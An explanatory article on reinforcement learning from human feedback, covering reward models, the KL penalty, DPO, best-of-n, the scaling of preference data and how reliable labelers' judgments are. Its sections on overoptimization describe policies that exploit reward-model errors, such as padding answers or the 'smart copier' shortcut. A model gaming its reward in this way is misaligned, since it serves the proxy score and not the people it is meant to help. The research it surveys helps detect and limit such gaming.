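# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Preference Data, Evaluation and What It Adds to Language Models

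## How language models are trained and where human feedback enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to score any answer, and training then adjusts the language model to write answers that score well. This last step uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things out and adjusts its behavior to get more of a numerical reward. In RLHF, the reward is the second model's score.

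The method became widely known in January 2022, when OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed users' instructions more reliably. Developers copied its training procedure for years and now combine RLHF with other methods in post-training, which is all the training after a model's first long pass over raw text.

### One prompt through the stages

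That first pass is pre-training. A developer gathers a very large amount of text, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* puts the usual amount at 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens, and a single trillion takes up 3 to 5 terabytes. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but only continues the text it is given. In the lecture's example, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It correctly supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and an Arizona senator, because next-token training had not taught it to stop after the answer.

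A language model trained only to predict text handles requests less well than half-finished sentences. Given the prompt "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old", GPT-3 might well respond with more phrases of the same sort, Fortune (2022) reported. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model might instead start explaining gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting how the text would continue if it came from "a random webpage". Either continuation can be a good prediction and still be useless to the person who typed the prompt.

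Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, deals with most of this. People write good answers to a range of prompts, and the developer trains the model to predict those answers token by token, as before. After enough examples, the model treats a request as something to answer, so it responds to the moon-landing prompt by explaining the moon landing.

An instruction-tuned model may still give a poor answer to a prompt. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) identifies two weaknesses in training by imitation. Imitation doesn't distinguish errors that matter, such as invented facts, from those that don't, such as picking the "wrong" synonym. It also teaches the model to copy the poor examples along with the good ones. If an instruction-tuned model writes five explanations of the moon landing, some clear to a child and some not, instruction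 tuning doesn't indicate which are clear. RLHF supplies that information by having people choose between the model's own attempts. After instruction tuning and RLHF, InstructGPT's answer to the moon landing prompt began "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

### From choices to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes the procedure in three steps. First comes the instruction tuning just described, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations written by people. Next, the model writes several answers to each prompt, paid labelers say which they prefer, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. Finally, the developer trains the language model with reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores as the reward.

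A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped out. The original layer gives a probability for every possible next token; the new one gives a single number. The reward model therefore takes in a prompt and a complete answer and returns a score. The labelers never supply a score themselves, only choices, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

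P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1 point more than B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time, since 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

For each recorded comparison, the developer uses the formula to compute the probability that the reward model assigned to the labeler's choice, then adjusts the model to raise that probability. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, called the loss. If the reward model scored the preferred answer 1 point above the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scored the preferred answer 1 point below, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger.

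Chess players will recognize the idea. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, likened the scores to Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. (On the usual Elo scale a reward gap of 1 is worth about 174 points.)

As with Elo ratings, only the differences between scores are meaningful. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, stress that adding the same amount to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine which score should be zero. Developers choose the zero point by convention. Stiennon's team, for instance, shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero. Because labelers only compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt's scores could also be shifted by a different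 amount without changing the predictions. A score of 4 for an answer to a cooking question and 2 for an answer to a legal one therefore does not show that the cooking answer is better.

The formula also simplifies how people choose. It assumes that as the gap between two answers grows, the chance of someone picking the worse one approaches zero. But labelers get tired and misclick at some steady rate, however obvious the choice is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. A deeper assumption is that everyone judges answers on the same scale of quality, which doesn't hold when people want different things from an answer.

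### Training against the score

Once the reward model exists, step three can run without anyone reading the answers. The language model, now called the policy, gets a prompt and writes an answer, and the reward model scores the whole answer. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. The usual algorithm in the early work was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model.

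The trouble is that the reward model only approximates what people like. If the policy trains on the score alone, it can drift into answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The symbols are these:

- x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy writes to it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer.
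- E stands for the average over many prompts and answers.
- π is the policy, and π(y|x) is the probability that it writes answer y when given prompt x.
- π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from just after instruction tuning.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].
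- β sets the price of moving.

The deduction for a single answer is β times the natural logarithm of how many times as likely the policy is as the reference model to write it. If the policy is ten times as likely to write a certain explanation of the moon landing, and β is 0.1, the explanation loses 0.23 points of reward, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. If the reward model scores that explanation only 0.1 points above the alternatives, the deduction outweighs the gain.

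Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most trustworthy. In earlier experiments on writing style, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labelers to judge style alone, and also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

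The objective has an exact solution. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. In this idealized form, RLHF reweights answers that the starting model could already write. Suppose two answers were equally likely at the start and one scores a point higher. With β at 1, the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other, which is the same 73% to 27% split that Bradley–Terry gives for people's preferences. With β at 0.1, it writes the higher-scoring one about 22,000 times as often, so it almost always chooses an answer that only a mild majority prefers.

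In practice, PPO only approximates this solution, and developers often add terms to the objective. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues added next-token training on pre-training text, weighted by γ, to stop the model from getting worse at other language tasks.

### Three related methods

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The exact solution gives the best policy in terms of the scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged it to calculate the scores from how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Putting these implied scores into the Bradley–Terry formula gives an ordinary training loss. Minimizing it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without sampling from the model during training.

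In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The language model itself is unchanged. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the selected answer scores higher than a single answer from the original model at most n/(n+1) of the time, which is 80% for n = 4.

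Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether an answer is right, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name for the last stage of its openly published training recipe, which came after instruction tuning and DPO. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes RLVR as a leading way to improve models at mathematics and code. The method depends on output that a program can check, and no program can check whether a six-year-old would follow an explanation.

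### From backflips to summaries

The ideas behind RLHF are older than language models, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces them to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Modern work starts with a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, who wanted to train systems on goals that a person can recognize but can neither demonstrate nor write down as a formula. Their recurring example was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. After 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour to make, the robot learned to flip and land upright repeatedly.

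They also tried tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the system to test how well human choices could replace it. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots did nearly as well as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results varied. On the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat the comparable algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress toward passing other cars. On Qbert, the system never got past the first level.

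Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pre-trained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (adjustable numbers in the network). Labelers compared four texts at a time and chose the best. About 5,000 of these comparisons were enough to make the model continue stories in a more cheerful or more descriptive style, and people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time. Summarizing was harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source but skipped the irrelevant opening. Labelers liked the results, but the researchers suspected that some were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy. If so, the model had learned that shortcut along with the labelers' preferences.

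A year later Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries, with larger models, closer supervision of the labelers and 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by the original posters 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Length explains some of the gap, because the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. Correcting for it took about 5 percentage points off their lead over the human-written summaries, which still left a clear advantage. OpenAI then extended this version of the method from summaries to the full range of its customers' prompts.

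In three years, the number of comparisons used for training rose from 900 for a backflip to nearly 65,000 for one kind of summary. The following sections cover why RLHF needs so many and why developers who already have a large stock must keep collecting more. Judging which of two answers is better also became a standard way to rank finished models, which raises the questions of how this changed evaluation and how far the rankings can be trusted when developers train models on the same preferences the rankings measure. The last question is what RLHF adds to a model that has already been through pre-training and instruction tuning.

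## Why RLHF needs comparison data and keeps needing more

RLHF uses comparisons because people find it easier to compare answers than to write them. A person who would struggle to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old can usually tell which of two explanations is clearer. Written examples also cost more. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe expert demonstrations as expensive and too few to cover everything people want from an answer.

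Meta found another reason to collect comparisons while training Llama 2, a family of models it released in 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the team compared 180 of its annotators' handwritten answers with the instruction-tuned model's, the model's were often just as good. A model gains little from imitating answers no better than its own, but people can still pick out the better of its attempts. Meta stopped collecting written examples at 27,540 and put more of its annotators' effort into comparisons.

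Developers also need to train the reward model on rejected answers. If they used only good ones, the model could fit them all by scoring every answer highly, and it would never learn to tell good answers from bad ones.

### InstructGPT's rankings and the loss

For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. To speed up the work, it asked labelers to rank between 4 and 9 answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers compares every pair, which gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so 4 answers yield 6 and 9 yield 36. Across all the prompts, that is between about 198,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

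Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on this loss:

loss = −(1 / C(K, 2)) · E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

Here y_w is the preferred answer in a comparison, y_l is the rejected one, and C(K, 2) is the number of comparisons in the ranking. The expression inside the brackets is the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability from the previous section. Suppose a labeler ranks four answers and the reward model ranks them in the same order, with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Three of the six comparisons have a score gap of 1, two have a gap of 2 and one has a gap of 3, so the average loss is 0.21. Dividing by C(K, 2) stops a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

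At first the team shuffled all the comparisons together, as if each were a separate piece of evidence. The reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, learning the particular examples instead of the general pattern. Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight comparisons, so with shuffling the model trained on the same text eight separate times. The comparisons also overlap in content, because if A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already implies that A beats C.

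The team fixed this by putting all the comparisons from one prompt into a single training update. The reward model then predicted labelers' choices on new prompts much better. Training also took less compute, because the model could process each of the nine answers once and reuse the scores in all 36 comparisons.

### When the policy leaves the data behind

A set of comparisons covers only the kinds of answers that labelers saw. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons used answers from models that had been instruction-tuned but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. Training against the reward model then changes how the policy writes. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that length is good in itself. The policy then learns to write increasingly long answers, well past the point where length helps, and no comparison in the data shows that these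 are worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much damage this does in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring real quality with human labelers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model, then optimized a language model against a smaller reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

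One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When the small reward model chose among 10 samples, it picked "A sponge". Among 100 samples it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model scored the tornado at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. Results for single prompts jump around, but the averages over many prompts follow smooth curves:

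best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

R is the gold score minus the starting model's average, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the optimization method. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of samples.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, best-of-n quality is d − 0.25d². Its slope, 1 − 0.5d, reaches zero at d = 2, where quality peaks at 1. A d of 2 means a KL of 4, or about 147 samples. At 60,000 samples, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, d is about 3.2 and quality has dropped to 0.66, barely more than the 0.64 from four samples. The small reward model's score never falls as n grows, so a developer watching only that score would not see the drop in quality.

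With best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where it reaches α²/(4β). With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). For α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement learning peak is at d = 2.7, where quality is 1.36.

Gao and colleagues suggest a different cause for each coefficient. The reward model makes random errors, so choosing the highest-scoring answer tends to select one whose score is too high. These errors make real quality rise more slowly than the score, which shows up in α, but they can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, which β describes, mostly to answers outside the range of the training data.

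Evidence from inside reward models supports this account. Miao and colleagues designed a reward model and compared its internal representations of answers from before and after RLHF, across 4 language models and 15 datasets. Answers that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model were consistently far from the instruction-tuned model's answers, while normal RLHF answers stayed close to them.

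In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy near the data, only had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, real quality was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend heavily on their training settings. Dropping the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods when quality is measured by GPT-4-judged win rates.

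Gao and colleagues' reward models of every size predicted choices little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, they all improved with more data. The extra comparisons had to be new, since training on the same 2,000 four times left real quality unchanged, while training once on 8,000 raised it substantially.

### Llama 2's weekly batches

For Llama 2, Meta collected new comparisons by having annotators write a prompt, read two answers and choose one. To make the answers less alike, Meta sampled them from two different variants of the model, with different amounts of randomness. Meta used pairs instead of longer rankings because it wanted as many different prompts as possible. Annotators also recorded whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or that they were unsure).

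Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches, from conversations that averaged 3.9 turns, and added about 1.5 million more from public datasets. It collected judgments of helpfulness and safety separately and trained a reward model for each, because the two can conflict. For example, a detailed answer about making a bomb may be helpful but is unsafe.

Meta also changed the loss to use the strength of each preference:

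loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r − m)

Here r_c is the chosen answer's score, r_r is the rejected answer's score, and m is a margin that is larger when the annotator saw a bigger difference between the two answers. With a margin of 1, a lead of 1 point gives a loss of 0.69, the same as a tie would give without a margin. The reward model therefore has to give clearly different answers scores that are further apart. This made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs that were easy to separate.

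Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. The following table shows how often each reward model agreed with the annotators on its own kind of data, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
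| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The overall figures look poor because many comparisons were close calls, on which annotators also agreed less. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on the clear cases matters most for improving the chat model. They also trained reward models of several sizes on the data as it accumulated. Larger models did better on the same data, and accuracy was still rising when all the available data had been used.

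Meta used the comparisons to train five successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to V4, it used rejection sampling, which meant picking answers from the largest model by best-of-n and fine-tuning the model on them. After V4, it followed rejection sampling with PPO. Before each new version, annotators compared answers from the latest model, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on answers unlike those it has seen.

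Meta had to keep old data as well as gather new data. V3 learned only from answers sampled from V2, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding back the best answers from all earlier versions.

The chat model overtook ChatGPT at V3 on scores from Meta's own reward models. Human evaluators rated the largest finished model about equal to ChatGPT, preferring it on 36% of prompts and calling 31.5% ties. Meta also checked its scores against a more general reward model trained on public data, and saw no sign that the policy was raising its score without improving. Touvron and colleagues thought the repeated updates might explain this. Their results don't establish that, because the amount of data, the prompts and the training algorithm all changed between versions.

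### Testing the value of fresh comparisons

Suppose a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, training a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues' curve predicts that final quality will be β·d·log k higher than with a single round. In the reinforcement-learning example above, final quality is 1.36 with one round, 2.30 with two and 3.24 with four. Fresh comparisons reduce only the damage from answers outside the data. The loss from random errors, which α describes, stays the same. Gao and colleagues point out that the formula must break down at some number of rounds, because it would otherwise predict unlimited improvement.

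Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of data collection on a small policy model with 410 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labelers. In each of four rounds, they collected 1,000 comparisons of the current policy's answers, trained a new reward model and optimized the policy against it. With a single round, real quality collapsed once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, and scores turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. After four rounds, scores stayed positive even at that distance.

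The experiment also helps separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of more data. In one version, the last reward model was trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, no more than in the first round, and still prevented the collapse. Pooling the comparisons from all four rounds worked best, so the older data still helped.

Restarting the policy from the instruction-tuned model each round was the most reliable choice, because a policy that had already learned to exploit one reward model often failed to recover under the next. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Meta's five versions therefore seem sensible, though we can't tell from models this small how many rounds a large one needs.

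Some researchers try to keep the reward model current without waiting for another batch of labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the reward model at every training step, using groups of answers the policy has just generated.

### How much more data helps

Recent studies disagree about how far reward models improve with more comparisons. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million comparisons from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They took pairs of answers to the same question and counted the one with more net votes as preferred. The results depended on the kind of test:

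- On answers with planted errors, or well-written answers that missed the point, models of every size kept improving as the data grew.
- On questions with a checkable answer, such as mathematics and code, mainly the larger models improved.
- On tests of people's or AI judges' overall preferences, more data brought no clear improvement.

Wang and colleagues suggest that style explains the last result. With more training, style influenced their models less, while the judges behind some of the tests favored longer or richer answers. A reward model can therefore get better at detecting flaws without agreeing with those judges more often.

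Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that the quality of comparison data mattered more than the amount. They gathered 40 million comparisons from public sources and kept 26 million after checks by people and AI models. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small, carefully chosen starting set did not improve the reward model, but adding checked ones kept improving it. Their 1.7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 75.2 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model they compared, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

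Differences in sources may explain why unfiltered forum votes helped Wang and colleagues while 12 million unchecked comparisons did not help Liu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues took their votes from one network of sites with one voting system, which they chose after finding that Reddit and Quora gave worse results. Liu and colleagues drew on more than 40 public sources, whose labels might not all follow the same standard.

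The studies also differ on whether larger reward models make better use of data. Gao and colleagues found that larger models generally improved faster as data grew, and Wang and colleagues found the same on questions with checkable answers. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), larger models were better overall, but their advantage shrank as data increased. That study also had a different task, using PRISM, a dataset for studying how preferences differ between individuals.

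A better reward model is useful only if it leads to a better policy, and the policy gains from adding comparisons shrink quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the labeler. For each amount of data, they found the number of samples at which best-of-n gave the highest real quality. That peak grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For their smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57.1% for a straight line. If the formula holds beyond the tested range, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise the peak by about 9%.

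Their theory also indicates how strongly to optimize against the reward model. Quality is limited by √(min(log M, K)), where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Setting K well below log M wastes some of the data, while setting it well above log M lets the policy start to exploit the reward model. In best-of-n sampling, KL grows with log n, so ten times as many comparisons justify roughly ten times as many samples.

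Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, got much more out of each comparison by changing when and how they collected it. They started from a 2024 study in which Hou and colleagues found that large increases in preference data barely improved RLHF. The team, at Google DeepMind, used a 9-billion-parameter model and a larger reward model to label the comparisons. In the standard version, all comparisons were between answers from the starting model. In the new version, the team updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, so the next answers always came from the latest policy.

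They also chose which answers to compare. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 answers, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predicted the outcome of every pairing. The labeler then judged the pair on which those predictions varied most. In one example, the task was to classify a remark about drinking water as positive or negative. The method selected "positive" and "Neutral", since comparing "Positive" with "Positive sentiment" would have given the reward model almost no information.

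This version needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the standard one trained on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project that the advantage would grow to a factor of 1,000 at 1 million comparisons, but they get that figure by extending the fitted curves far beyond the data.

This result is compatible with the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found, because the two studies collected comparisons differently. Aouad and colleagues' theory assumes that developers choose pairs without knowing how good the answers are, and all their comparisons came from one fixed model. Asghari's team used each batch of labels to decide what to ask next. For a developer with a limited budget, a few thousand well-chosen comparisons of the current model's answers may be more useful than a much larger set from an old model. However, both studies used a single reward model as the labeler, and human labelers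 often disagree about which answer is better.

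## How people's preferences are collected and how reliable the labels are

Labelers sometimes disagree with their own earlier choices as well as with each other. How much this matters depends on how a developer collects the labels and why people disagree.

### From prompt to stored record

Developers start by choosing prompts. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had labelers write the first ones, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions. Most later prompts came from customers trying early versions of InstructGPT. OpenAI removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one customer and filtered out personal details. About 46% of the prompts asked the model to write something, such as a story, and over 96% of the dataset was in English.

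Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset at Nvidia. They took prompts from two public collections of real chatbot conversations and balanced them by features such as topic and language. Two different models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. A developer training its own model would usually sample both answers from that model instead, to keep the data on-policy.

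In an invented example, a user writes, "My tomato seedlings are tall and keep falling over. What should I do?" Answer A recommends brighter light and replanting with the stem buried deeper, in 50 words. Answer B gives the same advice in 300 words, with headings and extra notes on watering and temperature. Under Nvidia's procedure, three to five people compare the answers independently. Each picks one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (+3), with no option for a tie, and explains the choice in a sentence or two. They can also mark both answers as invalid, which removes the example. They may search the web to check whether burying the stem works, but may not ask a language model.

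Nvidia's team then keeps the three scores that agree most and averages them. If even those three differ by more than 2 points, the team discards the example. With five labelers, the tomato comparison might shrink like this:

| Stage | What remains |
|---|---|
| Five labelers' scores | −2, −2, −1, +1, +3 |
| The three that agree most | −2, −2, −1 |
| Average, rounded | −2 (A is better) |
| Record for standard Bradley–Terry training | The prompt, A as chosen, B as rejected |

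The final record does not show that two of the five people preferred B, one of them strongly, or that the others chose A because it was short. It has the same form as a record with a much clearer winner. Liu, Shi and Sun give an example in which the user asks who the president of South Africa is. The chosen answer correctly names Cyril Ramaphosa, and the rejected one names Jacob Zuma. Standard training gives this comparison and the tomato one equal weight.

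Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point out that the strength of a preference is informative, as well as the choice itself. If people strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, they probably prefer B to C, even if nobody has compared those two. Meta used preference strength when it added a margin to Llama 2's loss. Kaufmann and colleagues tried to infer strength from response times, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. Some people are slower than others, so the method compares times only within groups, such as one person's choices. In simulations, it matched standard training with 61% to 83% of the data.

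### Choices in the design of the task

A developer could also ask people to rate each answer separately. Lambert notes that developers usually train on relative judgments and keep any ratings as extra information. One reason is that people use rating scales differently. In a study of aesthetic judgments, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a 5-point scale. Some annotators gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, while others did so 81% of the time. Annotators' rankings correlated more closely with the group consensus when they compared items in pairs (0.78 to 0.92) than when they rated them (0.71 to 0.87).

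Unlike comparisons, ratings show whether both answers were good or both were bad. The answer chosen in a comparison may still be wrong. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had labelers rate each answer from 1 to 7, tick boxes for problems such as harmful advice, and then rank all the answers.

Developers also have to decide whether to allow ties. Lambert describes a 5-point scale with a tie in the middle and an 8-point scale, used in Anthropic's early work, with no tie. A labeler who likes both tomato answers equally but can't call a tie has to find some reason to choose one, perhaps its length. But some people overuse the tie option. In the aesthetic study, annotators called ties between 0% and 26% of the time, and those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. Ties rarely reach the reward model. OpenAI encouraged labelers to mark ties but dropped them before training, and Nvidia's team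 dropped comparisons whose average rounded to zero, so these reward models had no examples of two equally good answers.

In longer conversations, labelers usually judge only the last answer, with the earlier turns as context. If they judge every answer, the conversation normally continues from the one they chose. Lambert asks whether the person who wrote the prompts should also be the judge. That person knows what they wanted but may favor answers that agree with them, while a separate judge has to guess what the user meant.

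Written guidelines can change which answer labelers prefer. OpenAI asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but these goals can conflict. It told labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A careful labeler could therefore follow both instructions correctly and make opposite choices about the same two answers.

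Guidelines may also influence the reasons people give. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Nvidia's researchers had a language model classify labelers' written explanations. About 90% mentioned matters of substance, such as correctness or clarity, and only 5.9% mentioned style. The researchers attribute this to their instructions, which told labelers to focus on substance. Labelers may have ignored style, or they may only have left it out of their explanations.

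The company that supplies the labelers may also affect the labels. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one company's workers compared answers to the English and coding prompts, and most often rated one answer clearly better. Another company's workers handled the other languages, and their scores clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its workers to give firmer judgments, though the non-English prompts may also have been easier, so the answers differed less.

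### How often labelers agree

InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, whose choices OpenAI did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time, even though they had not taken the screening test. In the earlier work on summaries, OpenAI's own researchers agreed on 73% of comparisons. In *TaP* (2025), agreement was close to 80% on 300 examples.

Percentages like these ignore how far apart two labels are and how often people would agree by chance. Researchers who use graded scales therefore often report quadratic-weighted kappa:

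κ = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

D_observed is the average squared distance between two labelers' scores for the same item. D_chance is what that average would be if each labeler's scores were randomly shuffled among the items. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated kappa for two datasets that had kept several people's labels for each item. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four labels each. In HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset, three to five people rated every answer, and the researchers derived preferences from the differences between ratings. The table below shows their results alongside figures from Nvidia's own papers, including *HelpSteer2* (2024).

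| Labels | Kappa |
|---|---|
| MultiPref, preferences | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, preferences, with all labels included | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings, first collection | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings, after quality control | 0.706 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, after filtering | 0.890 |

The kappa of 0.268 means that two MultiPref labelers were typically 73% as far apart, in squared distance, as they would have been by chance. The much higher figures at the bottom come from datasets that excluded some labels, so they don't show that people had come to agree. For HelpSteer2, at least two people reviewed each annotation, and Nvidia and its supplier excluded about half of the annotations. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the team removed the labels that disagreed most before calculating kappa, which raises kappa whether the labelers were careless or sincere.

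### What disagreement costs a reward model

Disagreement among labelers limits how accurately any reward model can predict their labels. Suppose 84% of labelers prefer answer A. A reward model that picks A will match a randomly chosen labeler 84% of the time, and no model can do better without knowing who the labeler is. Two random labelers will agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%, which is roughly the agreement rate reported for InstructGPT's labelers.

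If every comparison split labelers 84 to 16, two labelers would agree 73% of the time and the best possible accuracy would be 84%. They would also agree 73% of the time if labelers were unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, but the best possible accuracy would then be only 73%. More generally, if two labelers agree on a share *a* of comparisons, the best possible accuracy lies between *a* and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

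OpenAI tested how well reward models predict labelers' choices by dividing its labelers into five groups and training models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. Their accuracy may have been close to the highest possible, or as much as 11 points below it. The rate at which labelers agree with each other isn't enough to determine which, and developers who collect only one label per comparison can't calculate that rate.

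The cause of the disagreement also matters more than the accuracy of the labels. Suppose 90% of people prefer A, but a fifth of the labels are random clicks. The data will show a split of 82 to 18, and the gap between the scores will shrink from 2.2 to 1.5. A still scores higher, and collecting more labels makes this clearer.

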